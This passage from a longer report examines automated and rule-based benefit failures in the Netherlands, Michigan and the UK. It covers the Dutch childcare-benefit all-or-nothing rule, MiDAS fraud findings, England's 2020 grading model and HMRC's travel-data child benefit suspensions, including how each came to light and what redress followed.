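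About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax office, part of the Ministry of Finance, paid the benefit and recovered overpayments, while the Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for policy. Much of what is known about who knew what comes from *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). For this report, a parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

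### How a small shortfall became a debt for the whole year

The tax office pays the benefit in advance, based on the parent's estimate of the coming year's childcare. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves and be able to prove it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office cancelled the entire year's benefit and demanded all of it back if a parent could not prove the full payment or a signature was missing from the contract.

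Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the state advances €10,000. The mother should pay the remaining €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,500. If her benefit were proportional to the costs she could prove were paid, she would keep €9,583 and owe €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owed €10,000, or 24 times as much, and the office could reclaim benefits going back five years. In a more extreme real case, a parent had paid €11,775.56 of €11,891 in childcare costs for 2013, and the office cancelled her benefit over the missing €115.44. The court overturned that decision in April 2019.

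Poorer families received larger benefits, so they generally faced the largest debts. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by constitutional experts for the Council of Europe, mentions families who had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay several years in full.

The law did not clearly require any of this. Article 26 of the act on income-related benefits obliged parents to repay in full any sum the office was entitled to recover, but it did not specify how large that sum had to be. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the benefit of parents who had not paid their share. He called the strict reading arguable but saw room for a proportional one. He advised assessing each case individually, but the office chose the strict reading.

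Officials also could not make exceptions for hardship. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and also contains the highest administrative court, recommended a clause allowing such exceptions. The cabinet refused, essentially because the office would have to work mechanically and exceptions would slow it down.

Parents who could not repay could ask for a payment plan based on their income, and after two years the office stopped actively collecting the rest. But it refused such plans to anyone it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence. These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €1,250 a month on a debt of €30,000. If they fell behind, the office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

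Between 2012 and 2019, the office applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. When officials later checked a sample, they judged the label unjustified in 94 per cent of cases, sometimes because nobody had properly recorded a reason. A February 2016 memo proposed applying the label, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000, in order to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The inquiry committee could not establish what happened to the proposal.

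### Whole agencies under suspicion

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. The fraud did not involve childcare, but it led to a crackdown on all benefits. The Ministry of Finance gave the benefits department €25 million for extra checks, which the department had to earn back every year by reducing wrongful payments. Its managers worked towards that target until 2019.

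The tax office also set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue organisers of large-scale fraud. When the team suspected a childcare business, the office often went after the parents who used it, stopping the whole group's benefits before asking each family for proof. Officials called this the 80/20 approach because they assumed, without figures to support it, that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong and 20 per cent were honest. In 2015 senior officials noted that they should tell politicians about the effect on the honest 20 per cent. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no sign that anyone had acted on it.

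The CAF 11 case eventually exposed the practice. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of 232 families who used the same childminding agency, a business that matches parents with people who look after children at home. It then told nearly all of them to repay their benefits for 2012 through 2014. The team consulted fiscal investigators and prosecutors and concluded that the agency had not committed fraud, but the office went on treating the parents as suspects. It didn't tell them which documents were missing, so they struggled to write a proper objection, and it left some objections untouched for two years.

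### What the risk model did

The office also used a risk model trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored new applications on several dozen indicators and selected the riskiest for an official to check by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which is also a clue to nationality because immigrants usually receive theirs later in life. The data protection authority found that the use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

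The model influenced which parents had to produce evidence, but it did not calculate debts or decide that anyone had committed fraud. Officials judged the evidence, the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debt, and the label of intent or gross negligence determined how fast the parent had to repay. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent it selected for another reason could still have lost a year's benefit over a missing signature. A proportional rule would have made the debts much smaller without ending the discrimination.

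The families in CAF 11 came under suspicion because of the agency they used, so better software would not have protected them. Nationality may also have played a part outside the model. According to the tax publisher Nextens, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported after a joint investigation that the tax office had possibly used data on second nationality to decide whose benefits to stop. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the office was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. At a nursery in Almere, half the parents had lost their benefits, and almost all of them were of foreign descent.

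### One agency and one lawyer

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents in the CAF 11 case. After complaining to the tax office without success, she asked the National Ombudsman in March 2016 to start an investigation of his own. He sent her back to the tax office's complaints department, as he had done before, and did not open an investigation until November 2016.

She could see what was happening because the office had treated the parents as a group, so her clients had a lot in common. A parent who loses her benefit alone may well think she filled in a form badly, but individual mistakes can't plausibly explain hundreds of families at one agency losing theirs at about the same time. If the office had instead picked 232 families at random from the 583,000 that received the benefit, an agency with 300 clients would have had, on average, only 0.12 of them. Most agencies would have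 seen no cases, and no lawyer would have had a group to compare.

However, clustering alone was not enough. Parents at the childcare business De Appelbloesem had faced huge repayments years earlier, and parliament was considering a motion about them in 2010–11. Another group, at De Parel, came to ministers' attention in 2014. A motion to collect only the unpaid contributions from those parents failed. A cluster around one business also suggests that the business is crooked, and ministers generally saw these as fraud cases. González Pérez had clients at an agency that investigators had cleared, and she kept going for years.

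On 8 March 2017, González Pérez won an important ruling from the Council of State, which held that the office had stopped a CAF 11 parent's benefit carelessly and in breach of the rules. Five days later Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, sent its managers a memo that called the office's conduct reprehensible and urged them to compensate the parents. The managers discussed how to proceed but not the substance of the memo, and never filed it in the archive. When they invited González Pérez to discuss a solution, they asked her for more documents. She suspended the talks and contacted Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament.

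The Ombudsman published his report on 9 August 2017 and recommended apologies and compensation for the families. On 15 September the state secretary for finance, Eric Wiebes, told Omtzigt in answer to his questions that nothing had shown that the sudden stop had caused anyone unnecessary harm. He later told the committee that this answer was idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, took office in October, treated CAF 11 as an isolated case that the office had already fixed, and offered no general compensation. The harm had come to light through one cluster of cases, which made it look smaller than it was.

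### A court that heard the cases one at a time

The Council of State objected to how the office had stopped benefits in CAF 11, but upheld the all-or-nothing rule. In 2011 it had held, in a dispute over rent benefit, that the act gave the office no power to waive or reduce a recovery. It applied the same reasoning to childcare benefit and in 2013 rejected a parent's argument that the debt was disproportionate. On 8 June 2016 it explained in detail why the office could not take account of costs that a parent could prove they had paid. Zijlstra, a professor who analysed the case law for the committee, counted 46 later rulings that cited the 2016 ruling.

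The judges saw many cases, but in each they considered much the same narrow question of whether the parent had proved that she had paid all her childcare costs. Usually she hadn't. A single file did not show how many honest people the rule was ruining, and the judges could settle a new case by citing earlier ones. Zijlstra had trouble tracing some lines of reasoning back to their origin through the citations.

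The office also had the advantage of being a party to every case, while most parents came to court only over their own debts. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the office appealed and the Council of State sided with it. The Venice Commission noted that the office seemed to have withheld its general instructions from the case files.

Ministers, meanwhile, relied on the court. In late 2012, State Secretary Frans Weekers wanted to collect only the unpaid contributions from the Appelbloesem parents. After the court upheld a full recovery that December, his officials told him that the law left no alternative, and he gave in. In 2016 the office told the court that the law left it no discretion, and the court agreed. So the office's strict reading, which its own lawyer had considered only arguable, came to seem legally required.

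The Dutch court published its rulings, whereas few people could read the Australian decisions in which tribunal members had rejected the government's method. Most of the Dutch rulings favoured the office, so anyone who only counted them would have concluded that it was acting lawfully. To find the harm, they would have had to compare what parents had done wrong with what they had to repay.

### How the rule ended

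Persistent questions about CAF 11 from journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws led the tax office to re-examine the original investigation in June 2019. On 4 June Snel learned that the grounds for suspecting the parents had been too weak. He wanted to compensate them, but the cabinet waited for advice from an outside committee, partly because it feared the cost of setting a precedent. That summer he gradually realized that the office had treated parents in other cases the same way, but he let forced collection continue in those cases until parliament pressed him to pause it in early November.

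Snel and Tamara van Ark, the state secretary at Social Affairs, decided on 9 October 2019 to develop a proportional rule. On 23 October the Council of State reversed its case law, ruling that the childcare act allowed a partial benefit for parents who had paid part of their costs and that the office had to weigh the consequences for them. The government's new rule took effect on 25 December.

The October decisions by the ministers and the court together count as the stopping decision. The first signal is harder to date. The advice of 2009 raised a legal doubt but was not evidence of harm. By the end of 2012, tax officials were warning Weekers in writing about the harsh consequences for the Appelbloesem parents. The detection lag from then was nearly seven years, and the motion in parliament suggests it was longer.

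For most of that time, the main obstacle was acting on the problem rather than detecting it. Officials at Finance raised it with colleagues at Social Affairs in 2013 and again around the end of 2014, but those colleagues did not want to change the law. Neither group drew up a concrete proposal for their ministers to decide on. Some information also never reached the top. Parliament received Palmen's memo only in October 2020, after Omtzigt asked for it, and without its most important passages. It got the full text that December, after the inquiry committee read the missing advice aloud at a public hearing.

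### Inquiries, fines and redress

The committee published its report on 17 December 2020 and concluded that the tax office, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021 and stayed on as a caretaker. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) was milder, calling the failings serious and systemic but judging that the rule-of-law mechanisms had eventually worked. That is true of the Ombudsman, the press and parliament, although the parents in CAF 11 waited five years for compensation.

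A second parliamentary inquiry examined anti-fraud policy more broadly. Its witnesses included the owner of another childminding agency (transcript from the lower house, Tweede Kamer, 2023). In February 2024 the inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to people and the law, and warned that it could happen again.

In a decision dated 25 November 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality. In April 2022 it fined the office another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. DutchNews.nl reported in *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the authority's head had also accused the Council of State of discrimination.

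These fines are far smaller than the cost of redress, which was heading towards €12 billion in October 2026, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge of redress. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections are still pending. One foundation that handles claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

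The government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims by 2025, but that number may be much too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved in assessing claims told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more. If they are right, the state has paid at least €600 million to people it had not wronged, while keeping real victims waiting. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

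Other victims may still be missing from the count. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

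## Michigan's automated fraud findings against the unemployed

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The system could issue an accusation, uphold it, set a penalty and start collecting it before any employee had looked at the case. Like Robodebt, it spread people's earnings over weeks in which they had not worked. But the Michigan agency accused people of deliberate dishonesty and charged them five times the benefit, while Robodebt billed them only for the supposed overpayment and a 10 per cent penalty.

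The agency badly needed money when it ordered the system. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had criticized it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The specification, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention", even when the claimant had not replied.

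### How silence became fraud

Judge Alice Batchelder gave the fullest account of the process in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. She viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the claimants, as the law required at that stage, and no jury tested it. The two judges in the majority disagreed with her about the officials' liability, but they too called the program "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

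A case began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with their taxable earnings and found an overlap. MiDAS averaged earnings over each quarter, so someone who claimed benefits in January and started a job in March could appear to have hidden income while claiming.

MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "No". The outcome depended on a second question, which asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits. None of its eight possible answers was that she met the conditions. If she ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for her, MiDAS found her guilty of fraud. Four other answers led it to classify the overpayment as an honest mistake, and only "Other" took the case out of the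 automatic process. MiDAS also found fraud if the agency had not received her reply within ten days of the mailing date. Federal investigators later concluded that most of the automated findings were made for this reason.

Many people had little chance of replying. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it often sent notices to people who had long since found work. It mailed letters to whatever address was in its database, or sent emails telling people to check an online account they no longer had any reason to open. The post office returned thousands of letters, which nobody followed up, and other letters piled up unsent at the agency. People who received a finding could ring a number for more information, but the state auditor found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls unanswered.

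Michigan charged a penalty of four times the benefit, which a senior agency official called the highest in the country. Most states charged 10 to 15 per cent. Michigan also charged interest of 1 per cent a month. In Batchelder's example, a woman who had received $400 in benefits four years earlier would owe that sum, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest, or $3,232 in total. Actual demands were often far larger, and most of those that federal investigators examined exceeded $10,000.

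A finding became final if the person did not protest within 30 days. The system then took federal and state tax refunds and garnished wages by requiring employers to pay part of a worker's wages to the state. Kristin Mendyk discovered that she owed $32,758 only when she tried to claim benefits again three years later, after the agency had taken her tax refunds and part of her pay. She later went bankrupt, as did two of the other three claimants in the case. Carr reports that others lost their homes.

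### What the 93 per cent error rate covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time, comes from a review the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The reviewers checked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93.5 per cent. Carr and many others give this as the error rate of the whole system.

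The agency then reviewed the rest, after pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for everyone who had not appealed:

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
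| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

About 44,000 findings were therefore wrong. Applying the first batch's 93 per cent reversal rate to all 62,784 cases would give more than 58,000. If the final totals include the first batch, the agency reversed only about 57 per cent of the remaining cases. A random sample the size of the first batch, 22,427 cases, would have come within a percentage point of the true rate, so either the first batch was unusual or the reviewers later became stricter.

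The agency reversed almost half the findings even when an investigator had been involved. Adding a person to the process was not enough to make it reliable, although the cases with an investigator may have differed from those without one.

A reversal also did not always mean that the person had owed nothing. The agency reported that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the person had not earned the quarterly wages in the weeks they claimed benefits for. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, suggesting that some errors came from a major fault in importing data, which meant that the system often accused people on incomplete information.

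The cases from those 23 months involved 49,910 people, and the agency agreed to refund $20.8 million. That is about $470 for each reversed finding, far less than the typical demand, presumably because the state had not yet collected most of the money and some people still owed the original overpayment. The refund total also excludes what people lost through bankruptcy or eviction. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

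### How the automatic findings stopped

Lawyers for the unemployed were among the first to notice. Steve Gray, who directed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, saw a jump in fraud cases around the time MiDAS started and called it "robo-fraud", Michigan Public (2015) reported. His project was seeing one honest person after another facing the same charge. (He later ran the agency himself, until 2020.)

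Only about 5,000 of the nearly 68,000 fraud cases were resolved through appeals. One man had to pay a lawyer $2,000 that he had set aside for taxes before a judge cleared him. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of the appeals, according to a February 2016 state audit described in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That rate should have alarmed the agency. Batchelder writes that the agency privately sent judges its reasons for the accusations, and stopped assigning fraud appeals to those who objected to the practice.

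Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees to find fraud and that nobody had listened. The district court could not determine whether he had told Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or her predecessor.

Outside pressure grew quickly in 2015. In April, the United Auto Workers, the Sugar Law Center and several accused people sued in federal court, and in June the state auditor published a report. The stopping decision came around August, when Moffett-Massey ordered staff to switch off the automatic fraud findings. If the first signal was the jump in cases that Gray noticed in late 2013, the detection lag was a little under two years, less than half as long as Robodebt's.

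Why Moffett-Massey acted is less clear. She testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Batchelder suggests that she acted because the US Department of Labor had just learned about the automated findings and started to investigate. The agency denies that this was the reason. On 4 September a federal official told her that an automated system was not allowed to decide whether someone had committed fraud. Although she had already acted, she replied that no regulation prohibited it. The department formally found violations of federal law that November. With federal investigators, a lawsuit and her own staff all raising the same problem, keeping the system on would have been hard.

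Ending the automatic findings did not cancel those already made. From January 2016 Geskey oversaw staff who sent bankrupt claimants' files to the state attorney general, whose office could ask the bankruptcy court not to cancel the debts. The union's lawsuit ended in February 2017 with an agreement on safeguards, such as notifying people of an accusation and letting them respond. The plaintiffs had not asked for damages, WKAR (2017) reported, so compensation depended on a separate case in the state courts.

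### Six months to sue the state

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund on 16 June 2015. It cleared him completely on 30 September and returned the money. By then he had sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on the case in 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

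Under Michigan law, people seeking damages from the state must file a claim, or a notice that they intend to, within six months of "the happening of the event giving rise to the cause of action". The agency argued that Bauserman and two others who had joined the case, Teddy Broe and Karl Williams, had filed too late. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's first ruling in the case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, three courts each chose a different event as the start of the six months.

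| Court | When the six months began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Claims | When the agency cancelled the fraud finding | All three in time |
| Court of Appeals, 2017 | When the agency issued the fraud finding | All three too late |
| Supreme Court, 2019 | When the agency first took money | Bauserman and Broe in time, Williams too late |

Under the Court of Appeals' reading, Bauserman's deadline to file would have passed on 3 June 2015, thirteen days before the state took anything from him, and Broe's in January 2015, three months before he wrote to the agency to explain that he had never received its letters. The Supreme Court avoided this result by holding that a person has no claim for damages until they have lost property.

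The ruling still excluded most of the victims. Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, so the case could cover only people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. By then MiDAS had been running for 17 months. Someone whose wages the agency began to garnish in February 2015 was too late, even if the deductions continued all summer. The people harmed earliest, who were the least likely to have heard that the system was at fault, lost their claims. Of the roughly 40,000 people the agency initially estimated were affected, 8,205 were eligible, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

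Short deadlines protect a state from claims too old to investigate, but they work better for obvious harms, such as a car crash, than for a hidden computer fault. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2020) noted that Chief Justice Bridget McCormack had questioned in 2019 whether such a strict rule should apply to constitutional claims at all. In a different case, Justice Richard Bernstein pointed out that, without an exception in the law, victims would always lose if officials fraudulently concealed their claims for more than six months.

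### Damages and the settlement

The agency next argued that the claimants could not get damages even if it had violated their constitutional right to due process, which here meant proper notice and a chance to respond before the state took their property. State law let them appeal a benefits decision, and the agency had already returned Bauserman's money, but a refund does not compensate someone for an eviction.

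On 26 July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants by four votes to three. It held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied, because an appeal over benefits could not remedy the way the agency had taken the money. Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature could create a right to damages, and that the majority had usurped its power.

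The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 of 9,989 submissions qualified, with losses totaling $5,159,693, or about $1,600 each. MIRS reports that each person also received a supplement of $1,139, which brings the average to about $2,750. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to class members who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction. The lawyers received an estimated $6.6 million.

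Everyone in the settlement got back more than the state had taken, but they made up only about 6 per cent of the people in the agency's review. In July 2024, 377 potential class members still had to return a signed form by 19 August or risk losing their payment, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release by Aug. 19* (2024).

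### The claims against the suppliers

Mendyk, Patti Jo Cahoo and others also sued the companies behind MiDAS in federal court. FAST Enterprises had built the system from its own commercial software, and CSG Government Solutions had managed the project and helped write the specification. CSG had recommended spreading earnings over the quarter when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. It had also advised the agency to emphasize that failing to reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The agency ignored CSG's suggestion to tell people plainly that the questionnaire concerned fraud.

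Both companies argued that the agency had made the decisions. In 2021 Judge David Lawson ruled that there was enough evidence against them for a trial. He concluded that wrongful findings were a foreseeable result of CSG's recommendations and of the system FAST had built. He also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, because state law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

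But the judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because the outcome for each person would depend on whether they had received the letters. This left the companies facing a handful of individual claims instead of tens of thousands. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit dismissed the claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the case. The majority held that no earlier ruling had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unlawful when people could still appeal before losing any money.

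The four remaining claimants settled with CSG and FAST in January 2024 for $180,000, or $45,000 each if they shared it equally. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. No court decided whether the suppliers were liable.

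## Two errors caught quickly: England's exam grades in 2020 and UK child benefit in 2025

Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule lasted longer. Two British errors also affected thousands of people but ended much sooner. England's exams regulator withdrew its calculated grades four days after students received them, and the UK tax authority stopped its wrongful child benefit suspensions within three months of starting them.

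### Grades from a formula

The education secretary cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus. Instead, students would receive the grades they would most likely have achieved, according to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020). Ofqual regulates exams in England, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and which decide many university places.

Teachers gave the exam boards a predicted grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. For most classes, the model used only the ranking. Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a diagram from one of the exam boards, shows the steps. The model began with the grades the school's students had achieved from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted them for any difference in earlier exam results between those students and the 2020 class. It then assigned the resulting grades in the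 order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose 20 per cent of a school's past chemistry students got an A or better. Based on each group's earlier exam results, national patterns would have predicted 15 per cent for those past students and 18 per cent for the 2020 class. The school's 2020 share is then 20 + (18 − 15), or 23 per cent. In a class of 30, that is seven students, so the student ranked eighth gets a B however good her work is.

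The method is unreliable in small classes. In a class of four, each student is a quarter of the distribution, and three years of past results cover only about a dozen people. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades where a school had about five students or fewer in a subject, and combined them with the method's results for classes of up to about 15. Teachers had generally graded generously, so students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, tended to do better.

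Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) compared the model's grades with the teachers' and found similar adjustments for poorer students as for better-off ones. At the top grades, A and A*, the gap between the model's grades and the teachers' was larger for better-off students. The comparison grouped students by social background and not by type of school, so private schools could still have gained from their small classes.

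Results came out on 13 August. Nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades in England, or about 280,000, were lower than the teachers' grades. Most had dropped by one grade, which was enough for some students to lose a university place. Some of these reductions were correct, since the teachers' grades would have pushed national results far above those of any earlier year. But nobody could tell which students would have done better in an exam, and there was no exam paper to re-mark.

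Protests began at once. Scotland had published grades from a similar method on 4 August and abandoned them a week later, so English students already knew what to look for. On 17 August Ofqual and the government dropped the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students kept the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's. The reversal came three days before the results of GCSEs, the exams for 16-year-olds.

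The four-day lag is counted from publication. Ofqual had the first signal earlier, because only it could compare the two sets of grades before anyone received them. Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results day, since some schools might otherwise work out their results early. Releasing everything at once made the problem obvious, but the secrecy this required prevented schools from testing the model on their own students beforehand.

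### Flights out with no flight home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office to compare the list of claimants with airline passenger records, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). If the records showed a departure but no return for at least 12 weeks, HMRC suspected that the parent had emigrated.

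The records did not reliably show where people lived. Airlines submit passengers' details before travel, so the data include people who cancelled or missed their flight. The matching also left out ferries and trains, so a parent who flew to France and came back through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC not to decide residency from the data alone.

As a partial safeguard in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of a continuing UK job in the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. They cleared 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 families, of whom 1,411 (39 per cent) turned out to be eligible. HMRC still considered the pilot a success because it found fraud or error in 61 per cent of cases, compared with half in its other child benefit checks.

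Three changes then made the process worse. HMRC dropped the initial PAYE check because the experienced staff weren't available and it thought the work was too hard for the temporary staff who replaced them. For travel to most European countries, it sent people an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also matched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began.

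HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not a computer, decided on each suspension. But in practice the data match largely determined the outcome, because it had selected the families and staff no longer checked the tax records that might have contradicted it.

### How Dublin exposed the error

Many people in Northern Ireland use Dublin Airport, which is often cheaper and has more flights than Belfast. They can take a bus home across a border with no routine passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) describes a Belfast woman who flew to Italy in May 2025 while her son stayed at home and went to school. She came back through Dublin, and HMRC stopped her child benefit that October because it had no record of her return.

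Mark Toal, an NHS worker in Belfast, took his family on holiday to England in 2022. They flew home through Dublin, and the data showed them leaving the UK. Three years later HMRC asked him for the boarding passes.

The Detail, an investigative news site in Belfast, found the pattern, as The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* reported on 26 October 2025. When reporters asked about the cases, HMRC's press office said it had identified no wider problem. The Detail and the Guardian then found families across the UK who had lost payments, including a woman who had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

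HMRC had evidence of the Northern Irish problem from a pilot that ended in December 2024, at least ten months before it stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025. According to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, the pilot data flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left, an error rate of 78 per cent. The UK-wide results would also have shown HMRC that the PAYE check missed more than two-thirds of the flagged families who were still living in the country, many of them self-employed or on other benefits.

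Before the cuts, HMRC had assessed the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to advise people on tax and benefits, said it could have warned HMRC about Northern Ireland if anyone had told it about the scheme.

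### How quickly HMRC reacted

The National Audit Office credits HMRC with making changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, while The Detail reports that HMRC changed nothing until the press exposed the problems. The weekly figures in the audit suggest HMRC could have stopped earlier. Calls from affected families rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 1,131 the following week. Open cases also increased, but calls per 100 open cases still rose from 8 to 13.

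HMRC says it recognised the need to act around mid-October. Yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. About 60 per cent of the rollout's enquiries began on or after 6 October, by which time its records already showed the jump in calls. According to internal documents, weekly meetings were supposed to catch problems and allow a halt. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise, so managers who watched only that number would have missed the error.

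At the end of October HMRC stopped opening cases, apologised and began restoring payments. It brought back a simpler PAYE check, which had automatically cleared 5,327 families by mid-November, and it let other families confirm by phone that they were eligible.

The latest official figures come from a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee by HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the 23,800 families as eligible, or 61 per cent, and judged 9,300 ineligible. About 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 families were eligible, or 90 per cent. Elsewhere the rate was about 59 per cent, so more than half the suspensions would have been wrong even without the Dublin problem. If HMRC had restored the PAYE check at the start and it had cleared the same 5,327 families, about 9,000 others would still have lost payments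 they were owed.

Both totals are somewhat uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up on the form. Some people who confirmed their eligibility by phone may not have been entitled to the money.

Earlier counts made the scheme look much worse. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported more than 17,000 legitimate claimants and 1,019 incorrect claims at the end of 2025. HMRC later found recording errors in its data, which had also put the number of Northern Irish cases at 346, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The early counts were also skewed because families with good evidence tended to settle their cases first. In Marks's corrected figures, the ineligible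 share of closed cases rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent in February.

For most families the loss was modest and temporary. At 2026–27 rates, child benefit for two children is £44.95 a week, so a six-week suspension would withhold about £270. If the average eligible family waited that long, HMRC withheld somewhat over £3 million in total. This is a rough estimate, because HMRC could not calculate how long people waited. HMRC backdated the payments, and by April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

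### What made the errors visible

| Condition | Exam grades, 2020 | Child benefit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Results on one day | Yes | No, but nearly 90% of enquiries began within six weeks |
| Personal benchmark | The grade a student's teachers had predicted | The family's own knowledge of where it lived |
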